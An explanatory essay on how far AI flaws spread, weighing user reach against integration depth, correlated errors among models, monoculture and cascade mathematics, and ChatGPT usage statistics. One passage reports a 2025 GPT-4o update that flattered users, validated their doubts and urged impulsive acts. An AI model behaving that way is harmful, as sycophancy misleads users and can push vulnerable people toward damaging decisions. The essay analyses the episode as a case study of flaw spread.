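# Consumer reach, integration depth and how far an AI flaw can spread

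## What does it mean for an AI flaw to spread?

An AI flaw is a fault in a model or its settings that causes wrong, harmful or unintended outputs or actions in some class of situations. The flaw spreads when it begins to affect more people, organisations or machines. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to answer whatever a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public as chatbots. The same models are built into code editors and office software, and are being added more slowly to the systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies.

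The public took up chatbots within months, but hospitals and utilities need years to build a new technology into their work. It is therefore an open question whether the number of users or the depth of integration determines how far a flaw spreads and how much harm it does.

### How one model reaches all its users

Most people who use a language model use a hosted one. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs, on its own servers, and the app sends each user's messages there over the internet. Many machines share the load, but they all hold identical copies of the weights. If the developer replaces those weights, or edits the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), each user's next message can go to the changed model, and nobody has to install or approve anything. A flawed update can therefore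 reach all users within hours.

Cost pushes the industry towards this arrangement. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to particular tasks, are so expensive to build that they are worthwhile only if they are used repeatedly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws, gives Anthropic's model Claude as an example of this reuse. People reach Claude through a website, through an API (which lets other companies' software call the model) and through products with Claude built in, such as the code editor Cursor. Users seldom know which version they are talking to. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that consumer services hide version changes, and that outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed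 it.

A faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how quickly a flaw can spread. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and a small group of trial users had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

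The flaw reached everyone in about a day, and the full fix came about five days after the rollout began. OpenAI delivered both centrally, so the fix reached users as widely as the flaw had. The episode is good evidence of how fast a flaw can spread, but it is hard to judge the damage because OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the flattery harmed.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download instead. *Picking on the Same Person* reports that in November 2022 the language model BERT had 24 million downloads in a month. Downloaded copies don't update automatically, so a new flaw spreads only as fast as people download the new file, but the developer also can't remove an old flaw from copies people already have.

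### The same wrong answer in three places

Cattell and colleagues distinguish flaws from ordinary mistakes, usually by whether the failure is repeatable. They use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss the odd message, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Similarly, a model has a flaw if it gives a maximum dose ten times too high whenever someone asks about a certain heart drug, while one garbled dose among thousands of correct ones is an error that users should allow for. Cattell and colleagues also accept that some outputs are so unacceptable that a single occurrence counts as a flaw.

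Definitions of "flaw" differ, and the difference matters for the heart drug example. Cattell and colleagues count unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the designers defined. Under that definition, a developer could reply that it never meant its chatbot for dosing. This is one reason Cattell and colleagues want the scope to widen when unforeseen uses become common. Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The broader definition is more useful here because an overdose does the patient the same harm whatever use the developer intended.

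Suppose the wrong maximum dose appears in replies to a curious reader, a doctor and a piece of hospital software. The reader has no prescription and soon forgets the number. The doctor is checking the dose before prescribing the drug. She knows the usual range and a pharmacist will review her order, so the patient is harmed only if both of them miss a tenfold error. The hospital software sends patients' records to the model and orders the dose given in the reply without human review. Its first patient gets ten times the safe amount, and so does every later patient for whom it orders the maximum, until somebody notices the error.

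The model and its answer are the same in all three places, but the *integration depth* differs. Integration depth is how much a process depends on the AI system, which is determined by what the system may decide or do, who checks it, and what happens if it fails. It is almost zero for the curious reader, modest for the doctor and very high for the ordering software.

*Reach* is the number of people or systems that use a model in a given period. A simple count would record the reader, the doctor and the software as one user each, though the software may serve thousands of patients. *Severity* is the size of the harm to each person or system that the flaw affects, which in these examples ranges from a forgotten number to a death.

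*Exposure* means being in a position where the flaw could affect you, whether or not it does. Longpre and colleagues similarly distinguish a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to harm, from an incident, an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Exposure is easy to confuse with reach, but either can occur without the other. Most of the model's users never ask about heart drugs, so they add to its reach without being exposed to this flaw. The hospital's patients are exposed although they have never opened a chatbot.

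A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, falls somewhere between the doctor and the ordering software. It was built by Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe its failure in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The tool had looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Epic had trained it on clues that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. That clue was present in the old records but absent when a prediction would have been useful. Physicians still decided how to treat each patient, which limited the harm from false alerts but gave less protection to patients whose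 sepsis the tool missed.

### Deployment and diffusion

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language model. Innovation is the development of products and applications from those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the essay, splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Its examples are language models for invention, an AI code editor for innovation, individuals making simple apps with AI for early adoption,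 and extreme personalisation for adaptation.

In the heart drug example, invention produces a model that can answer questions about doses, and innovation turns it into the chatbot and the ordering software. Adoption happens when one hospital buys the software. Diffusion is well advanced when most hospitals have reorganized their pharmacies around it and no longer employ anyone to read routine orders. The wrong dose may be in the model from the beginning but have no effect until nobody reads those orders.

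Deployment means making a model or product available to users. It falls between innovation and adoption, and people often mistake it for diffusion. "Deployment is not diffusion", Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up to the essay. They care about how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. For example, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also point out that doctors' use of AI includes mundane jobs such as transcribing dictated notes, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation hinder reckless use.

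Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that new AI capabilities now become available to everyone at once. In the 1990s, people came to the internet gradually, as computers grew cheaper and connections faster, and they learned along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor think this change has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster because people must keep deciding whether to use each new capability.

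Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw the boundaries differently. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed operationally, and when society begins to change measurably. They define operational deployment as integration into widely used products or workflows, which includes part of what Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion. They accept that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after initial adoption. But software can spread almost instantly through the cloud, and they warn decision-makers against assuming that past delays will persist.

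Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They seem to use "deployed" for everything that follows development, but the word's meaning affects when the risks would begin. They would begin on release day if "deployed" means only release, but years later if it means diffusion, when institutions have come to depend on the system. Whether harm takes that long to appear is disputed.

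### Three meanings of "spread"

To say that a flaw has spread may mean that more people are exposed to it, as happened in a day with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Exposure can also grow when a flaw affects more than one company's models. Longpre and colleagues describe universal flaws, which can affect many general-purpose systems at once, and complain that whoever finds one must report it to each developer separately.

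They may instead mean that the harm to each affected person has grown. If the doctor stops checking doses because the model has been right all year, the likely injury is far worse, even though the flaw and the number of users haven't changed.

Or they may mean that the harm has passed to people who never used the system, like the hospital's patients. Research on hiring and lending has examined this most closely. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone and nothing unexpected goes wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to correlated failures, in which many users or organisations fail in the same way at the same time because they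 rely on the same component. Equally accurate models often disagree about particular individuals, so an applicant whom one employer's model wrongly rejects may do well with the next employer's, but will meet the same error everywhere if every employer uses the same model.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used one résumé-screening service, so a flaw in that service could affect applicants to many large employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes part of this concern, arguing that a single shared algorithm may not make the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. Whether or not sharing an algorithm increases this kind of exclusion, its errors affect applicants, who did not choose the software.

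A flaw can spread in one of these senses and not in another, and this affects the value of a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that alerts people to a danger before a much larger harm occurs. A warning is useful only if enough time passes between the first sign of a flaw and the large harm. Suppose the curious reader notices the absurd dose and posts it online, and the developer corrects the model a month before any hospital connects its ordering software. In that case, the warning came in time. If hospitals had connected the software the previous year, the post and the first overdose could fall on the same day. Sycophancy was recognized about two days after full release, in a product that mostly gave advice and did not act on it.

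Sarma and colleagues conclude that when to respond depends on the kind of harm. They argue that policy on jobs can follow observed changes in the economy, while safety measures should follow what models can do, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before many people have it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too fast for regulators to intervene in time, but as of April 2025 they had seen no example of adoption that fast in consequential tasks.

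Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks, which fits the intuition that institutions will have time to find a flaw before it can do grave damage. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm.

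## What does reach multiply, and what does depth multiply?

Altman's warning multiplies a small misalignment by hundreds of millions of people. That calculation leaves out what people do with a wrong answer and how much it costs them. With those included, the harm that a flaw does in a week is roughly the product of five numbers:

weekly harm = people exposed × share who meet the flaw × share who act on it unchecked × loss per case × knock-on factor

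The knock-on factor is 1 if the harm stops with the people who acted on the flaw, and 2 if other people lose the same amount again.

The number of people exposed depends mainly on reach. If a billion people use a chatbot and any of them might ask the question that triggers the flaw, all of them are exposed. The share who encounter the flaw depends on the flaw itself and on what people use the product for. The last three numbers depend mostly on integration depth, which affects whether anyone checks the output, how much is at stake in each case, and how many others rely on the process. Depth can also expose more people, such as patients whose hospital uses the model.

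### Two invented flaws

Suppose a chatbot with 1 billion weekly users sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling subscriptions. Call this flaw A. In a given week, 1% of users get the bad advice, 5% of those follow it without checking, and each of them loses $20. In total, 500,000 people lose $10 million that week.

Flaw B is in a system that 200 organisations, such as clinics and benefit offices, use to run their daily work. Each organisation serves 50,000 people, and the flaw stops all 200 for a week. Paper forms and other fallbacks protect 80% of those people. The other 2 million lose $500 each, or $1 billion in all.

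| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Share who meet the flaw | 1% | 100% |
| Share with no check or fallback | 5% | 20% |
| Loss per case | $20 | $500 |
| Knock-on factor | 1 | 1 |
| Harm in one week | $10 million | $1 billion |

Flaw B does 100 times as much total harm as flaw A, even though A exposes 100 times as many people, because the average loss per exposed person is $100 for B and one cent for A.

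The order is easy to reverse. Suppose nobody notices flaw A for 52 weeks, and the organisations affected by flaw B have better fallbacks that protect 99% of people. Flaw A then costs $520 million and flaw B costs $50 million. With flaw A unnoticed for a year, flaw B costs more only if the fallbacks protect fewer than about 90% of people.

The total harm also depends on how long the flaw lasts, and depth affects that too. A clinic that can't open because of a flaw will notice on the first morning. Someone who loses $20 may never find out why, so a flaw that costs each victim little can last a long time.

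A dollar total also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. If 50 million people lose $20 each, the total is the same $1 billion as in flaw B, but most people can absorb a $20 loss and many can't absorb a missed month of benefits. The formula still helps identify which number an argument depends on. Altman's argument holds only if the share of people who act unchecked stays well above zero across a huge population. Narayanan and Kapoor's holds only if checks and fallbacks work where each failure does the most harm.

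### When many organisations fail at once

The formula treats each case as separate, but flaw B caused a correlated failure that stopped 200 organisations in the same week.

Suppose ten organisations each have a 1% chance of failing in any given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to plan for. If all ten rely on one faulty component and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%, or about one week in every two years.

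The average number of failures is the same in both cases, at one every ten weeks. When the ten organisations fail independently, at least one is down in 9.6% of weeks, and usually only one, whereas organisations that share the component all fail together in 1% of weeks. If each failure did the same harm regardless of what happened elsewhere, neither arrangement would be better on average.

Each failure usually costs more when others happen at the same time, because organisations act as each other's fallbacks. The estimate for flaw B assumed that fallbacks protect 80% of people even with all 200 organisations down. Suppose instead that half of this protection comes from neighbouring clinics taking in patients, which is possible when one clinic stops but not when they all do. Then 6 million people are unprotected, and the loss is $3 billion.

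Organisations don't need to share much for this to matter. Suppose the ten run different software, but a tenth of each one's 1% risk comes from a component they all share. The chance that they all fail together is about 0.1%. That is 10¹⁷ times what it would be if their failures were independent, even though the correlation between any two is only about 0.1.

In computer security this is known as the monoculture argument. Kleinberg and Raghavan trace the analogy to farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop if every plant is the same. In the best-known version, *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that most of the world's computers were open to the same attacks at the same time because they ran Microsoft's operating systems. Such widespread failures can also happen without an attacker, as in July 2024, when the CrowdStrike outage stopped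 Windows machines around the world. A monoculture involves both reach, because many organisations use the same component, and depth, because they cannot work without it.

### Tight coupling and cascades

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties determine whether a failure stays small or spreads through a whole system. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and with little slack, so nobody has time to step in or find a substitute. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't easily see. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff were.

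The ordering software in the heart drug example is tightly coupled. There is no delay or person between the model's answer and the order, so a far larger share of wrong answers takes effect unchecked than when a doctor looks up the dose.

Interactive complexity mainly increases the knock-on factor. If the same software also ordered stock for the pharmacy, a tenfold dose for one patient could use up a drug that another ward needs. Staff there would see only a shortage, with no obvious link to a dosing error.

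In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out mathematically how such knock-on failures can grow. They consider two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, in which each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

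Now suppose some of the stations fail at random. Their computers lose power, and the computer network breaks into pieces. The computers outside the main piece stop working, which shuts down the stations they control. This cuts off more stations, and the process continues until the damage stops spreading or almost nothing is left.

The result depends on *p*, the fraction of stations that survive the initial failure, and *k*, the average number of links per node (a node is a station or a computer). If the links are random, a single network keeps its main cluster as long as *p* × *k* is above 1, while for the two interdependent networks *p* × *k* must be above about 2.46. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it loses its main cluster, but the pair collapses after losing 39%. The pair also collapses suddenly. According to the equations, an initial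 loss of 30% leaves 56% of nodes working, while a loss of 40% leaves almost none.

A single network survives random failures better if it has a few hubs with very many links. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a pair of interdependent networks is more fragile with hubs than with evenly spread links, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title as theirs, gives an example in which the failure of one power station ends in a blackout across more than half the system.

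The mathematics leaves out repairs, backup generators and partial dependence, so 39% is not a forecast for any real power grid. But the mathematics shows that the knock-on factor can vary. An organisation could add one dependency after another and see only small failures, until a slightly larger failure brought down everything. Deep integration creates dependencies of this kind, whereas a billion people who ask a chatbot about their subscriptions mostly don't depend on each other's answers.

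### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A hospital might try to avoid correlated failure by choosing a different AI developer than its neighbours use, or by asking several models and taking the majority answer. Either approach works only if the models make mistakes on different questions.

*Picking on the Same Person* tests whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. For example, if two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, we would expect both to wrongly reject the same 1% by chance. If both wrongly reject the same 4%, the score is 4.

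In experiments with credit and census data, the failures of models trained on the same records usually overlapped more than those of models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups' error rates were almost identical, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one test with photographs of celebrities, models adapted from the same foundation model had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch. A shared foundation model therefore doesn't establish that two products will fail together, because how each developer adapts it also matters.

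Different suppliers can also fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial services for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, Microsoft's service failed on 22% of recordings, IBM's on 26% and Google's on 47%. If the failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

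Improvements at one company did little to fix the cases that both competitors also got wrong. Across all the services, these cases made up 27% of the errors an improving system could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000 harder ones. It measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

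Models from the same company agreed more often, as expected. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. This is a problem for institutions that want variety, since hospitals and banks will presumably prefer the most accurate models.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Variety therefore helped a great deal, though much less than independent judgements would have.

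Studies from 2026 find shared errors in other kinds of task:

- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The errors of any two had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82.
- **Judging.** *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Gemini. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07.
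- **Law.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- **Rough estimates.** In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59.

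Because of these correlations, asking several models provides fewer independent answers than the number of models suggests. By a standard formula, *n* answers with an average error correlation of *r* are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers are worth about 1.65. Six leading judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about 1.9. At that same correlation, a hospital that sees six models agree on a dose may think it has six independent opinions when it has the equivalent of fewer than two.

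Even this formula may be too optimistic about the worst case, in which every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Similarly, the correlation between any two of the ten organisations with one small common component looks harmless, but the chance that all ten fail together is high. However, Chen's result rests on only 17 problems, and some of those could be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would mark correct answers wrong.

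In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether such studies measure shared flaws at all, although Garg and Raghavan had both helped raise the concern about monoculture in earlier work. They object that some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model gets the easy half of an exam right, and each model independently has a 40% chance of failing each question on the other half. Each model is then wrong on 20% of the whole exam, so a researcher who considers only overall accuracy would expect two models to be wrong together on 4% of questions. They would be wrong together on 8%, even with no link between them.

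Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of exam answers that Kim and colleagues used, this time allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues also found that this correction can hide real monoculture. Researchers can only judge how hard a question is for models by how many get it wrong, so if all the models have the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlations shrank to noise. The correlations reappeared as the team added other companies' models. The team concludes that it can't tell which explanation is right for the exam data.

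The dispute matters less for the spread of harm than for the choice of safeguard. If two models give a patient the same wrong dose, the second is no use as a check, whether they share a blind spot or the question was hard. But Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling facial expressions that all three commercial systems had misread. For cases like these, a person is a better safeguard than another model, and whether a person is still there to look depends on how deeply the organisation has integrated the system.

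### Do people make the same mistakes too?

Arguments against shared algorithms usually compare them with people who decide independently, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof does. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets an independent opinion and can hire the evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm has already hired that candidate.

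Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough for each of two firms to prefer it, whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for losing a second opinion. Both firms then adopt the algorithm and hire worse people on average than if neither had. A nearly perfect algorithm would still be an improvement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) adds that, in the class of hiring markets it models, the total loss has an upper limit and doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

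The proof assumes that human evaluators' errors are independent, which is often untrue. *Picking on the Same Person* points out that hiring managers with the same needs or prejudices reject the same applicants. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on the same set of skin images, and found that the dermatologists were even more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong on the same image. If doctors would have shared an error anyway, replacing them with one model reduces the variety of errors less than the critics suppose.

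Still, people's errors don't overlap completely. *Picking on the Same Person* cites a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview, so an applicant who met prejudice at one firm could do better at another. The models in the dermatology comparison were also more likely to succeed or fail together on darker skin, which wasn't true of the doctors. Shared human habits usually take years to form, whereas an update to a hosted model can give every user the same new error within a day.

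*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* defends shared algorithms more broadly, arguing in part that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm makes all the decisions. One correction then reaches everyone, as OpenAI's reversal of the sycophantic update did.

The main argument, however, is about scarcity. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, although sharing an algorithm changes which ten. This is a good reply to the fear that monoculture will shut more people out of work, but it doesn't apply to the heart drug, because the number of patients who can receive a wrong dose isn't fixed. If 200 hospitals use the same faulty software, all of them can overdose their patients in the same week.

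## What do the headline user counts show?

The formula for weekly harm starts with the number of people exposed, and the obvious source is the user counts that AI companies publish. ChatGPT's is the largest. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), about the company's September developer conference, mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users". A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), still put the figure at a little over 1.2 billion in December, with over 100 million paying customers. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, so the count tripled in less than two years.

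If every user were a different person, about one in seven people on Earth would now use ChatGPT in a given week.

### What each company counts

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active if they sent a message in the previous seven days. Someone who asked for a recipe once that week counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours a day.

The user count is also probably somewhat higher than the true number of people. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, explain that OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts therefore counts twice, as does someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop without logging in.

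Google and Meta publish monthly user counts, which include people who use a product only every two or three weeks. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, points out that these counts are therefore not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* reports a monthly estimate for ChatGPT's app from the market research firm Sensor Tower.

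| Product | Latest count | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Week | IT之家 |
| ChatGPT app | 1 billion (May 2026) | Month | Happy Mag |
| Gemini app | 1 billion (August 2026) | Month | TVN24 |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion (autumn 2025) | Month | TVN24 |

Meta's figure is the hardest to interpret, because Meta has put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, warns that some of the billion users may have triggered the assistant once by accident. In Epoch AI's poll of Americans, Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, though WhatsApp is more popular in other countries. Google has also added an AI mode to its search engine. People who come across AI in this way are exposed to its flaws even if they weren't looking for it. They are unlikely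 to act on anything from an assistant they opened by mistake and closed again, but they may well act on a wrong dose they read while searching the web.

The counts also overlap. In the same poll, 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini, and presumably many of them had used both. Adding up the companies' totals would therefore overstate how many people use AI.

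A company's user count can also cover either a product or a model. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that "our models" reached more than a billion people. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that this total included people who used the models through other companies' products, and that ChatGPT itself passed a billion only later. The broader count is more relevant to a flaw in a model's weights, because the flaw is present in every product that uses the model.

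### What people use chatbots for

Chatterji and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of what people do with ChatGPT. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model classified each message by topic and by whether it was likely to be part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No human read the messages, but the team had checked the model's classifications against people's on a public set of chatbot conversations.

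In June 2024, 53% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. A year later, the share was 73%. Work messages more than tripled over that year, to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion a day.

Three topics made up about 77% of conversations:

- **Practical guidance** (29%) includes tutoring, how-to advice, and help with health and fitness.
- **Seeking information** (24%) is close to ordinary web search.
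- **Writing** (24%) is mostly editing, translating or summarising text that the user supplies.

Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email, in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

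In nearly all of these cases, a person reads the answer before anything else happens, so most consumer use is near the shallow end of integration depth, like the curious reader's in the heart drug example. Users may still fail to check the answer, and a mistake in an edited email or a translated letter may reach someone else.

Six of the seven researchers were affiliated with OpenAI, and outsiders can't read the private messages to check the labels. The sample leaves out people who said they were under 18, users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted conversations. It therefore can't show how children use ChatGPT, and it may miss some of the most sensitive conversations.

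Newer data are similar. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three topics lead, although messages about images and other media have grown to 7.8% of the total. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that the balance between work and other use followed past trends. Epoch AI's poll, which didn't rely on OpenAI's data, found that 58% of AI users had looked up information in the past week, 32% had got help with writing and 30% had asked for advice.

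The pattern doesn't hold for every AI product. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. OpenAI's own regularly updated usage statistics, *Signals individual data* (2026), cover only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. They leave out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use. A flaw in model-written code could therefore matter much more than one would expect from the 4.2% figure.

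### How much people use them

In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. That is fewer than four a day, though a small group of very heavy users could be raising the average. By November, the app's average user was spending 17 minutes a day in it, according to Epoch AI.

Some people counted as weekly users don't use AI every week. In Epoch AI's polling, well over half of both men and women had used at least one AI tool in the past week, but only 38.9% of people said in November 2025 that they used such tools at least once a week. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, but many people may also use AI one week and not the next.

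People tend to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The analysis excluded people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, so it better describes people who took to the product than people who didn't. Still, users can come to depend on a model more each month while the headline user count stays the same.

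The use of "thinking" models shows how quickly a company can change the way people use its product. The daily share of under 1% in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* dates from before August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to thinking automatically. Until then, users had to choose a thinking model from a menu. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying, a few days after the release, that daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

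Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that about 5% of users had a paid subscription in April 2025. If we treat all paying users as Plus subscribers, the overall share rose from at most 1.3% to about 8%.

Even after the change, over 90% of users didn't use thinking on a given day, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion. But usage was so low before the change partly because users had to find the right option in a menu, and OpenAI removed that obstacle for hundreds of millions of people at once. Light use of a hosted product is therefore weak protection against a flaw in one of its features, because the developer can turn that feature on for everyone.

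### Small shares of a very large number

Light use can also concern grave matters. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental distress in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
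|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI cautioned that the estimates were rough and the groups overlapped, so the three rows can't be added together. If the same shares applied to 1.2 billion users, about 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show possible signs of suicidal planning. But the models and their users have changed since then, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

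Questions about health are far more common. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* describes a January 2026 OpenAI report in which health accounted for just over 5% of messages, but one in four users asked about it each week. By July, more than 300 million people were asking about health each week, according to OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026).

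The total includes questions about medical bills and insurance as well as illness. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* notes that OpenAI's January report can be considered marketing and doesn't discuss whether the answers are accurate. However, Becker's reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, when it is harder to ask a doctor to check an answer.

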